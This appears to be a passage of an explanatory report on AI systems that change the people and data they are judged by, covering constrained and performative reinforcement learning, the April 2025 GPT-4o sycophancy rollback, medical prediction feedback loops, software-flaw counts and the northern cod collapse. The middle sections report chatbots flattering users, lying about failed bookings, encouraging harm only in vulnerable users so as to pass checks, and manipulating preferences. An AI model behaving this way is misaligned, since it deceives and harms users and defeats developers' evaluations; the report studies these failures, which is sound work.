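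The method also depends on quick feedback. A lender may wait many months to learn whether a borrower will default, and will approve many other loans in the meantime. Gibbs and Candès later extended the method so that it adjusts its own step size, which helps it respond to sudden change, but it still can't correct for an error until the outcome is known.

### Limits for agents that act in sequence

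For a reinforcement learning agent, the safety limit applies to the expected total safety penalty over a whole sequence of actions. *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023; a CMDP is a constrained Markov decision process) studies agents that repeat a task for K episodes while the world changes between episodes. Its variation budget B adds up the largest changes from each episode to the next in the rewards, the safety penalties and the rule for moving between states.

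Their agents handle change by discarding what they have learned at regular intervals and starting again, because old data describe the world as it used to be. The faster the world changes, the more often they should restart. In the version for small problems, the agent also keeps a running total of how far it has fallen short of its safety target. As the total grows, the agent gives safety more weight when choosing each action.

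For larger problems, if the agent doesn't know B in advance, Wei and colleagues prove that the total violation over K episodes grows no faster than

K^(7/8) B^(1/4)

apart from logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the problem. Dividing by K gives the average violation per episode. Over 100 million episodes, a budget of 1 gives an average of at most 0.1, leaving those factors aside. That sounds useful. But once B reaches the square root of K, the formula gives K, or a full unit of violation in every episode, and collecting more episodes no longer improves it. With 100 million episodes this happens at B = 10,000, when the world changes by an average of only one ten-thousandth per episode.

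The bound is much better if the agent does know B, because it can then choose the right interval between restarts, even without knowing what the changes will be. The total grows as K^(3/4) B^(1/4), and the average in the same example falls from 1 to 0.1.

Wei and colleagues also prove that the violation can be zero. The agent aims for a slightly stricter limit than the real one and uses the difference to make up for its mistakes while learning. This works only if, in every episode, some policy meets the real limit with a margin to spare. The theorem also requires many episodes, more than 10^39 even for a tiny problem with two states, two actions, one step per episode, a budget of 1 and a margin of 0.5. Constants in such proofs are usually far larger than practice requires, and in a simulated grid world their agent quickly learned to satisfy the limit. Two other agents failed there, one built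 for changing worlds without safety limits and one built for safety limits in a fixed world.

"Zero violation" can also include episodes that exceed the limit, because Wei and colleagues add up the expected violations over all episodes, and episodes below the limit cancel out episodes above it. Suppose a delivery robot may cause one unit of damage a day. If it causes none for nine days and ten units on the tenth, its total violation is zero.

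### When the agent uses up its own budget

Under active change, B depends on what the agent does, so the agent can't simply look it up. The robot from the first section earns 8 for walking and 10 for running, but each run lowers all later rewards by 5%. If it walks every day, nothing changes and B is zero. If it runs for five days, the reward for running falls by about 2.3.

This makes the bound hard to use. Wei and colleagues' agents find a suitable value of B by trying several guesses and favouring those that earn good rewards while meeting the limit. If the agent's behaviour changes the world, each trial may add to the total the agent is trying to estimate. An agent could also satisfy the bound while steadily worsening its own situation, because a larger B permits more violation.

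A better-informed agent would predict a policy's effects before adopting it. Researchers call this *off-policy evaluation* when the data come from a different policy. Active change makes this harder because a policy's future performance depends on how long the agent has followed it. The robot, for example, would earn about 80 in total over ten days whether it ran or walked every day, but over twenty days it would earn 128 by running and 160 by walking.

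Chandak, Shankar and colleagues can make the prediction because they assume that the way the world changes stays fixed. Their method first estimates how well the new policy would have done on each past day. It then estimates how following that policy on one day would have changed its performance on the next, and extends the pattern into the future.

The data must contain examples of the actions that the new policy would take. If the robot has only ever run, its records don't show whether walking would have worn the motors less. The pattern in the data must also continue. If worn motors began to wear out faster, the forecast would be too optimistic, probably most of all when the robot was close to breaking down.

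### Performative reinforcement learning

Debmalya Mandal and colleagues extended the theory of performative prediction to sequential decisions in 2023. In their framework, the rewards and the rule for moving between states both depend on the deployed policy. A policy is performatively stable if no other policy would earn more reward in the world it produces. They showed that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the world responds weakly enough, as in the retraining theorem for predictive models. Their version also needs a *regulariser*, an extra term in the objective that discourages extreme policies.

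Stable policies can be worse than optimal ones here too. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives the first method that provably reaches an optimal policy in a reasonable amount of computation. Unlike ordinary retraining, which treats the current world as fixed, the method deploys slightly different versions of a policy, compares the reward each receives in the world it produces, and uses the differences to estimate how to change the policy to improve the true objective.

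The proof requires the world to respond smoothly and every state to keep a minimum chance of being visited. The regulariser must also be strong compared with the world's response. Chen and Huang mainly use one that gives the agent a bonus for acting randomly, so the policy they find is optimal for reward plus that bonus. The more strongly the world responds, the larger the bonus has to be. Their method also searches only policies that give every action at least some minimum probability. This may be harmless in a recommender system, but it is dangerous if one of the actions is to accelerate towards a pedestrian.

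What if the world's response isn't smooth? For predictive models, Farina and Perdomo found that choosing at random from a mixture of models gives approximate stability however people respond. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, shows that this doesn't carry over to agents that act in sequence. He distinguishes two kinds of stability, which differ in how they weigh the possible improvements to a policy:

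- *Local stability* weighs an improvement in each state by how often the deployed policy visits that state.
- *Global stability* weighs it by how often the alternative policy would visit that state.

A mixture of policies can always reach approximate local stability, even if the world responds in sudden jumps. But large improvements may still be possible at a locally stable mixture. If an agent gives up early in a long task, it rarely reaches the later stages, so its poor choices there hardly count. Mandal constructs a chain of states leading either to a permanent reward or to permanent failure. In this example, some mixtures are perfectly stable locally, but every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount.

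Mandal recovers global stability, up to an error, by setting a limit, *v*, on how much the rule for moving between states can vary from one policy to another. The rewards may still respond in any way. With a discount factor of 0.99, the error in his guarantee is on the order of a million times *v*, while the total reward can't exceed 100, so the guarantee is informative only if *v* is less than about one ten-thousandth. He also proves that no method learning from sampled runs alone can reduce the error below roughly 100 times *v*.

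These results concern reward, and neither paper includes a separate safety limit. A stable policy can be dangerous in the world it produces, just as a stable predictive model can have high risk. Suppose an agent followed the lender's procedure, moving from a safe policy to slightly different ones and leaving room for the world's reaction. The first section's formula for how far rewards can move also applies to costs. With the same discount factor and costs of at most 1 per step, an agent with a measured cost of 9 and a limit of 10 could tolerate a change of only about 0.0001 in the rule for moving between states, even with no sampling error. The lender could tolerate much larger changes because each loan was a single decision, whereas the effects of small changes can build up over an agent's hundreds of steps.

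### Experiments with damaged robots

These guarantees are too weak to show how well safe learning methods work in practice. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested eight methods on simulated robots. They scheduled the changes themselves, so the experiments concern passive change, and they told the agents when each change happened.

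In one task, a running robot called a half-cheetah had to cover as much ground as possible without exceeding about 3.2 metres per second. Every million steps, it lost a leg or got one back. A second task did the same with a four-legged "ant". In the third, a robot arm had to turn off a tap, press a button and close a drawer without tipping over a mug of coffee in its way. Safety was measured by counting each step above the speed limit for the runners, and by the mug's tilt in degrees for the arm.

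Some methods, such as CPO and CPPO-PID, are designed to keep behaviour within safety limits. Others are designed to avoid *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does this by penalising changes to the parts of the network that mattered most in earlier tasks. Coursey and colleagues added two variants. Safe EWC subtracts five times the cost from the reward. CF-EWC leaves the reward unchanged but gives weaker protection to parts of the network that were associated with unsafe behaviour. The table gives averages over five runs for six of the methods, with PPO, a standard method that addresses neither safety nor forgetting, as the baseline.

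| Method | Half-cheetah reward | Half-cheetah cost | Arm success rate | Arm cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 577 | 1% | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 6,423 | 88% | 130,253 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 6,294 | 79% | 126,259 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |

Safe EWC had the lowest safety cost on the half-cheetah and earned more reward than the methods designed only for safety. It also had the lowest cost on the ant, 312 against 9,181 for PPO. The robot arm results are less encouraging because CPPO-PID and Safe EWC kept the mug fairly steady but rarely finished the task. An arm can avoid spilling the mug by staying well away from it, so a low violation count is hard to interpret without the success rate. The arm's costs also varied greatly between runs and tasks, and for PPO the standard deviation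 was more than twice the average.

The result most relevant to safety guarantees is that violations rose at the start of a new task, even though the safety rule hadn't changed. CPO's violations jumped when the arm moved from the tap to the button, and again when the button task returned. The agent had apparently learned to keep the mug upright as part of turning off a tap, not as a general rule. Safe EWC avoided the jump, but this may be partly because it seldom attempted the task and so had less to forget.

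CF-EWC was meant to make an agent safer by letting it forget unsafe habits more easily, but the agent did not become safer, and its costs were close to those of ordinary EWC. Coursey and colleagues conclude that future methods should preserve safety rules explicitly. They also tried adding Safe EWC's penalty to the network's training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward, and the results matched those of ordinary EWC to the last digit. They suggest that the penalty was too weak compared with the other terms, but an exact match suggests that it had no effect. A cost that the agent has already incurred is a fixed number, and adding a fixed number to a loss doesn't change how training adjusts the network.

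### Adapting fast enough

If violations cluster around changes, an agent might do better to become more cautious before a change arrives. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) tried this with a simulated car merging onto a highway while traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor quality changed. The car predicted upcoming conditions and adjusted its safety limits, such as the minimum gap to the car in front. It also became stricter when it had used much of its risk allowance.

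Without limits, the car averaged 165.1 violations and a reward of 178. Fixed limits cut violations by 97%, to 4.76, and reward by a third, to 119. Adaptive limits cut the remaining violations by two thirds, to 1.55, and the remaining reward by 8%, to 110. That is a good trade-off if each violation is a near-collision. But the system read traffic conditions directly from the simulator, whereas a real car would have to infer them from its sensors and would sometimes be wrong.

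One part of that system compares how fast conditions are changing with how fast the agent can adapt. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) examines this idea separately. The agent summarises current conditions as a list of numbers and forecasts how far those numbers will move. It compares the forecast with past shifts from which it recovered safely. If the forecast shift is larger, the agent tightens its limits through an adjusted reward, which penalises risky actions during learning, and a *shield*, which replaces any action that looks too dangerous with a safer one.

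The baseline agent violated the safety rules in 6.9% of the 1,000 steps after a change. The adjusted reward alone reduced this to 5.6%, the shield alone to 5.1%, and both together to 4.4%. The shield alone was best at preventing bursts of violations. The violation rate in the worst stretch of 1,000 steps was 3.4% with the shield alone, 5.4% with both mechanisms and 8.4% with neither.

These figures probably don't measure recovery from a change. Traffic conditions had a 50% chance of switching at every step, so each window of 1,000 steps contained about 500 further switches. The baseline's violation rate was 7.0% between 3,000 and 5,000 steps after a change, almost the same as just after it. If the agent had struggled at first and then adapted, the later rate should have been lower. The experiment shows that the safeguards reduced violations in rapidly changing traffic, but not that they did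 so by helping the agent through a difficult transition. The paper also doesn't fully report how well the car performed its task, so some of the improvement could come from more cautious driving.

*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes a later system that relies more on forecasting and faces less frequent changes, with traffic conditions changing only between episodes. The car forecasts these conditions at least ten episodes ahead and uses conformal prediction to put a margin of error around the forecast. It then considers several sequences of steering and braking, and accepts only those that keep a safe distance under all the conditions within the margin. If none qualifies, it takes a cautious fallback action. The method substantially reduced collisions, including in traffic that changed more than the training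 traffic did.

The forecast relies on conditions following a pattern that the car can learn from previous episodes. Other drivers could break that pattern by learning how the car behaves. If they noticed that it always gave way, they might start cutting in front of it, and the car's record of earlier traffic would only show how they drove before they noticed.

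## Do deployed AI systems already change the people and data they are judged by?

The applicants and drivers in the previous section were simulated. Real people respond to AI systems too, but the evidence is uneven. Some of it comes from controlled experiments and some from company records collected for other purposes. In medicine, much of the argument is still theoretical.

### A chatbot that pleased its users

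On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to an earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

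OpenAI's last stage of training is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

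OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Offline tests, which run a model on stored questions, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small number of users and tracks their ratings and usage. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No test in the release process specifically measured sycophancy. The company released the model because the users who tried it liked it.

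By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that a deployed model changes people, because users' tastes may not have changed at all in those few days. The model did change, and OpenAI had trained it partly on ratings and then judged it partly by ratings. A larger A/B test would only have shown more precisely how much people liked it. Unlike the lender in the first section, which had the right loss but test cases from the wrong population, OpenAI tested the right population, people actually using the new model, but measured the wrong thing.

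OpenAI also describes a slower change in how people use ChatGPT. It was seeing more requests for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and these had not been a main focus of its safety work.

### What a model can learn from approval

Researchers had already shown in simulations how training on ratings could go wrong. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small, safety-trained open model. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version and trained it to produce more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated.

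Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot learned to tell users that failed flight bookings had succeeded, because users couldn't see the errors and gave bad ratings when they were told about them. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage users who said they wanted to use drugs or commit violence.

In another experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such encouragement, and their descriptions included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage those users while still giving everyone else sensible advice. If a developer allowed harmful replies in up to 5% of conversations, a chatbot that harmed every vulnerable user would still pass, because its rate would be only 2%. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem either, because the trained chatbot scored the same as the original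 model.

Filtering the training data helped in some settings and backfired in others. When a second model removed harmful conversations, the booking chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but began talking people out of their trips. This is harder to detect, because advising someone against a trip can be reasonable.

Most of these simulated users had fixed tastes that the chatbot could exploit. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a system can change the tastes themselves. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. He rates the first one −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. If showing him nothing scores 0, a system that plans three steps ahead does best by converting him, since −100 + 100 +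 100 = 100.

A system that planned only one step ahead would not try to change Bob's preferences, but it might show him clickbait, which gets clicks immediately but loses users' trust later. Another option is to judge every outcome by Bob's initial preferences. If he was already a conspiracy theorist, the system would work to keep him one, and asking him later would only confirm that he liked it. Similarly, the data that a performatively stable model produces never give a reason to change it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each one either risks undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system would often do nothing.

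### Experiments with real users

Since 2025, researchers have tested some of these ideas on people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports one experiment with hypothetical conversations and one with live chats. People who received sycophantic answers trusted the model's competence more than people who received non-sycophantic ones, by 6% in the first experiment and 8% in the second. They also rated their answers more highly.

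Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran five studies with 3,075 participants in total. One followed a representative US sample for three weeks. By the end, people using a sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. When participants could choose between styles of AI, most preferred the sycophantic one. It made them feel most understood, though they didn't think its advice was better.

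So people can change within three weeks in ways that a developer tracking their preferences would count as a success. The April update to GPT-4o lasted less than a week, probably too short for such a change to show.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar problems in ordinary use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They used a language model to flag conversations with *disempowerment potential*, meaning those that could lead users to false beliefs, value judgements that weren't really their own, or actions that conflicted with their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations analysed. But in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average.

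Ratings did reflect some of the harm. Approval was well below average for conversations with signs that the user had already acted against their own values, often with regret. But it was above average for conversations with signs that the user had adopted a false belief. This makes sense if users don't realise the belief is false, since they can only mark a conversation down for harm they have noticed.

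User ratings may not be the main source of sycophancy. Developers normally train a chatbot first on large amounts of text, then on examples of good answers, and then on people's preferences between answers. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models after each stage. Before preference training, the models' scores on three sycophancy tests were already at least 92% of their scores afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Earlier evidence was mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one group found sycophancy in models with only the first stage of training, but a later test on OpenAI's models did not reproduce this.

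Yang and colleagues' results are a good reason not to treat user ratings as the root cause of sycophancy. But their models learned from fixed, published datasets, so the study can't show what happens when a company keeps retraining on its current users' ratings. GPT-4o had also been through all the usual training stages long before April 2025, and that month's update still made it more sycophantic.

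### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

In medicine, a model can harm patients while its measured accuracy improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that uses predicted survival to decide which patients with advanced cancer receive radiotherapy. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital wants to reserve it for patients who are likely to live longer.

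Suppose the hospital has 1,000 such patients and has always treated everyone. Half have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours, which tend to respond better to radiotherapy, and 40% of them survive six months with treatment and 20% without it. A model trained on the hospital's records correctly predicts a survival rate of 60% for the first group and 40% for the second. The hospital then decides to treat only patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 50%.

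| | Treat everyone | Treat slow-growing only (the model's policy) | Treat fast-growing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing | 300 of 500 | 300 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
| Survivors, fast-growing | 200 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 200 of 500 |
| All survivors | 500 | 400 | 500 |
| Correct predictions | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

In the row of correct predictions, a predicted chance of survival above 50% counts as a prediction that the patient will survive. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. It is one of the most common measures of a medical model.

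Under the model's policy, 100 more patients die within six months, yet both measures of accuracy improve. The model separates the two groups better because the hospital has stopped treating the patients who were already doing worse. The best policy is to treat only the fast-growing tumours, which spares 500 people a useless treatment without causing more deaths. But this policy changes neither measure, so a hospital that judged policies by accuracy would choose the model's harmful policy instead.

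van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the AUC can't fall in such cases if the hospital treats only patients with good predictions and the treatment doesn't reduce any group's chance of survival. Their proof covers a simple setting, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature, the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, they found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

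A check of *calibration*, which compares predicted rates with observed ones, would at least show that something had changed, because the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20% did. But good calibration doesn't show that a model is useful either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, it either didn't change anyone's treatment or changed it only where treatment made no difference.

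The usual remedy for poor calibration is to retrain the model. Here, retraining would lower the prediction for fast-growing tumours from 40% to 20%. The new prediction would be perfectly accurate, but the hospital would keep withholding a treatment that works. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give an example with a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Because the cutoff is 10%, doctors don't offer the machine, and the patient dies. After five years of such decisions, the hospital retrains the model, and the prediction for these patients falls to 0%. If the machine improved during those years, the data would not show that it could now help them.

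The opposite can happen when a model leads doctors to give more treatment. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 40% chance of dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors give them fluids early, and only 20 develop it. The model appears to have predicted twice the true risk, although it helped prevent 20 cases. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that the models that lead to the most successful treatment may look the least accurate, and that doctors may stop using them as a result.

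These examples are all hypothetical, but doctors do use predictions this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that some scores for small-cell lung cancer exist specifically to avoid overtreating patients with poor prospects. Neither paper estimates how many patients such scores have harmed. An ordinary hospital dashboard would not reveal the number, because the model would appear to work well.

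### A surge in known software flaws

Counts of reported software security flaws are large and easy to find, but harder to interpret. Researchers who discover a flaw usually report it to the software's maintainers, and it then gets an entry in a public catalogue called CVE. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives two counts of the entries for 2026. The security firm VulnCheck had recorded 100,222 by 13 November, and the tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025.

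Disclosures more than doubled, from a total of 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Greig (2026) in *Google*, a news report on Google's security research.

AI's share of this is less certain. A VulnCheck researcher told reporters that AI drives the majority of it, but the catalogue credits only 442 flaws, about 0.5% of the year's total, to Anthropic, whose Glasswing programme uses AI to search for them. If the researcher is right, most of the rest would have to come from the many other people and companies now using AI tools, and nobody has counted those flaws directly.

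Finding more flaws should make software safer once someone fixes them. Some large companies have kept pace, including Microsoft, which fixed more flaws in October than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Elsewhere, fixes have lagged. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. About 4% had therefore been fixed, though maintainers may have had little time to address the newest reports.

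Attackers have also responded, but less dramatically so far. In July, VulnCheck found that attackers had used only about 1% of the flaws discovered with AI, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*. For all recorded flaws, the firm puts the share at a steady 1.4%. But the total number of recorded flaws has doubled. If the share was also 1.4% in 2025, CVE.ICU's totals imply that the number of exploited flaws rose from about 670 in that year to nearly 1,400 in 2026 so far. Google counts far fewer, presumably by a stricter standard, but its count also rose, from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, an increase of about two thirds in the monthly rate.

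Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare software before and after a fix, identify the flaw, and attack users who haven't installed the fix. If so, this is active change, because each fix also gives attackers information. A company that took a month to install updates may have been fairly safe when this analysis took skilled people weeks, but it is much less safe if AI can do it in hours.

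AI has also changed the data that defenders rely on. Security teams often treat public exploit code, which demonstrates how to attack a flaw, as a sign that real attacks are likely. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) describes VulnCheck's reviews of such code. By mid-August the firm had reviewed more than 17,800 examples and write-ups, equal to 87% of its total for 2025. Fake exploits written by AI were now common for high-profile flaws, and the firm rejected entries most often because they contained no exploit code. A program trained on older data to predict attacks from the presence of exploit code would therefore raise more false alarms.

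The disclosure counts also don't show whether software is becoming more or less secure, because they depend on how hard people search as well as on how many flaws there are. The catalogue of disclosed flaws could keep growing while the number of undiscovered flaws fell, or it could stop growing because maintainers were too overwhelmed to process reports.

### Telling a response from drift

Much of this change might have happened without the deployed models, since patients, users and software change for many reasons. The cause matters because it affects whether retraining is a sensible response. Retraining suits passive change, such as the ageing population that Fybish and Susnjak (2025) mention in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, but for the transplant patients it reduced a 9% chance to 0%.

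The best-documented medical case so far looks more like drift. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans to study a score that the US veterans' health service uses to predict hospitalisation or death within 90 days. Among veterans in the top tenth by predicted risk, the share who went on to be hospitalised or die fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores.

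The score may have caused its own decline, but the COVID-19 pandemic may also have contributed. The health service deployed the score in January 2019. In the study's yearly figures, the share was about 18.4% for the scores of December 2018 and 15.7% for those of December 2019. Accuracy would have dropped in this way if staff had used the score to find veterans at risk and keep them out of hospital. However, the outcomes for the December 2019 scores ran until March 2020, when the pandemic was starting to disrupt hospitals.

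Calculated from the same yearly figures, the hospitalisation rate fell by a little under a quarter among both flagged and unflagged veterans between the 2018 and 2020 scores. If the score had prevented hospitalisations, the rate should have fallen mainly among flagged veterans, so the figures fit a general fall in admissions much better. This isn't conclusive, since the pandemic may have affected the sickest veterans differently from the rest.

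Sharma and colleagues faced the same difficulty with Claude. In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released two new models. The releases alone may not explain the rise, because it continued gradually over several months. It also appeared within high-risk subjects such as relationships, so a change in what people talked about can't fully explain it. Users may have become more willing to disclose their problems, perhaps because they had grown used to Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

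Improvements in the model could have produced such a rise without any change in the number of risky conversations. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 50 are risky and 600 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model halves the complaints, the total falls to 700 and the risky share rises from 5% to 7.1%. Sharma and colleagues conclude that they can't attribute the trend to any single cause.

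Separating a response from drift requires knowing what would have happened without the system. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how a person's preferences develop with the system against how they would have developed if it had done nothing. Nobody can observe both for one person, but a randomised trial can approximate the comparison for groups. Both medical papers recommend *cluster-randomised trials*, which randomly assign whole wards or teams of doctors to work with or without a model. Suppose survival falls from 50% to 40% in wards with the model and from 50% to 47% in wards without it. Apart from chance differences between wards, three points of the fall are then drift and the other seven are the model's effect. Comparing only survival before and after the model was introduced would wrongly attribute all ten points to it.

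Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence than the trend in Claude's ratings because they compared people using different kinds of AI over the same three weeks, so general changes during that time can't explain the differences. OpenAI's A/B test also made this kind of comparison, but it could detect only the changes it measured.

Trials can take years, and a model may be out of date by the time the results arrive. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* discusses a faster option, which is to look for decisions that doctors made without seeing the AI's prediction, or cases in which they gave treatment even though the AI predicted a poor outcome. This requires records of how people acted on each prediction, which Wisconsin's schools, for example, did not keep. The method can also mislead, because doctors who ignore a prediction of a poor outcome may have noticed that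 the patient looked healthier than the data suggested.

If a change reverses after a system is withdrawn, that is evidence that the system caused it, but a lasting change doesn't rule that out. For example, someone who has drifted away from friends while confiding in a chatbot won't necessarily get them back when the company restores an older model.

Some AI systems affect everyone, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. Every organisation that uses common software faces the same attackers and reads the same catalogue of flaws, whether or not it uses AI. The nearest substitute may be to compare organisations that started using AI to search for flaws at different times. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* provides some of the necessary data, namely the number and severity of flaws each organisation has reported since 2020. Someone would still have to find out when each organisation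 began using AI.

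## How did fisheries collapse while their managers were measuring them?

The number of fish a fleet lands, like the number of software flaws in a public catalogue, depends partly on how hard people look for them. Boats can keep up their catches from a shrinking stock by searching for longer, buying better equipment or going wherever the last fish gather. In the 1980s, Canadian government scientists estimated the size of the northern cod stock off Newfoundland every year, drawing much of their evidence from the fleet's catches. The stock still collapsed, and the government closed the fishery in 1992.

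Northern cod is the stock of Atlantic cod that lives off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. People had fished it for about 500 years before industrial trawlers depleted it within a few decades, as Schijns, Froese and colleagues recount in *Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada*. Catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, and foreign ships took more than four fifths of that. By 1978 they had fallen to about 140,000 tonnes. Canada had extended its control to 200 nautical miles from the coast in 1977, and it cut the foreign fleets' share so that the stock could rebuild.

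### From catches to quotas

Baird, Bishop and Murphy, in *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*, give the government scientists' own account of the quotas that followed. The scientists based their advice on a fishing rate, F. If nothing else killed any fish, a year of fishing at rate F would leave a fraction e^(−F) of the catchable fish alive, so a rate of 0.2 removes about 18%. A common choice, F0.1, is the rate at which a little more fishing would add only a tenth as much to the catch from each young fish as it would in a barely fished stock. For northern cod this was 0.2. From 1977 the scientists advised fishing at 80% of that rate until the spawning stock reached 1.2 to 1.8 million tonnes. In 1983 they believed it had, and they began advising the full rate.

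To turn a rate into a quota in tonnes, managers had to know how many fish there were. They estimated this mainly from past catches, using a method called sequential population analysis. Once nearly all the cod born in a given year are dead, scientists can add up how many the fleet caught at each age, allow for natural deaths, and work backwards to how many must have been alive at the start.

The method is fairly reliable for much earlier years. It is weakest for the latest year, the one that matters for the next quota, because most of the fish alive in that year haven't been caught yet. The scientists therefore adjusted the end of the reconstruction until it agreed with a separate index of abundance.

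The managers had two indices of cod abundance. One came from research ships, which towed nets at randomly chosen positions whether or not fish were likely to be there. The other was catch per unit effort, the tonnes that commercial trawlers caught per hour, statistically corrected for vessel type, area and season. The survey index always indicated a smaller stock. According to Baird and colleagues, the assessment usually settled on a figure midway between the two, although nobody had a justification for weighting them equally. Murphy and Shelton (1997), in *Commercial Catch Rate Data as an Index of Cod Abundance*, checked the record year by year and found that averaging was less common than this suggests. The scientists averaged the two results in the assessments of 1984, 1986, 1987 and 1989, and in 1983 they used the catch rates alone.

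The catch-rate index more than tripled between 1978 and 1985. Later reconstructions suggest that the stock grew only by a factor of about 1.6 from its low in 1980 to its peak in 1985. Baird and colleagues attributed part of the difference to the Canadian fleet getting better at fishing.

The worst error was in the 1987 assessment, and it came mostly from the survey. In 1986 the research ships caught far more cod than in the two previous years, and the stock could not have grown that fast. But the water near the sea floor had been unusually cold in 1984 and 1985, and the surveys had also found fewer flatfish, which hardly anyone was fishing for. So the scientists suspected that cold water had kept cod away from the nets in those two years, making the earlier figures too low. This was a reasonable argument, and it made the high figure for 1986 easier to accept.

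The estimate for 1986 was about 1.5 million tonnes of cod aged four and over, but later data cut it to about 0.9 million tonnes. The 1988 quota of 266,000 tonnes was 18% of the original estimate and 30% of the revised one. Averaging the two indexes did not prevent the overestimate, because both were too high by then.

### Why catch rates stay high while fish disappear

An index is *hyperstable* if it falls more slowly than the stock it is meant to track. Fisheries scientists often describe the relationship as

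index = a × biomass^b

where *a* is a constant that sets the scale. If b is 1, the index is proportional to the stock, so an 80% fall in biomass produces an 80% fall in the index. If b is 0.5, the same fall in biomass lowers the index by only 55%, and if b is 0.2, by only 27%.

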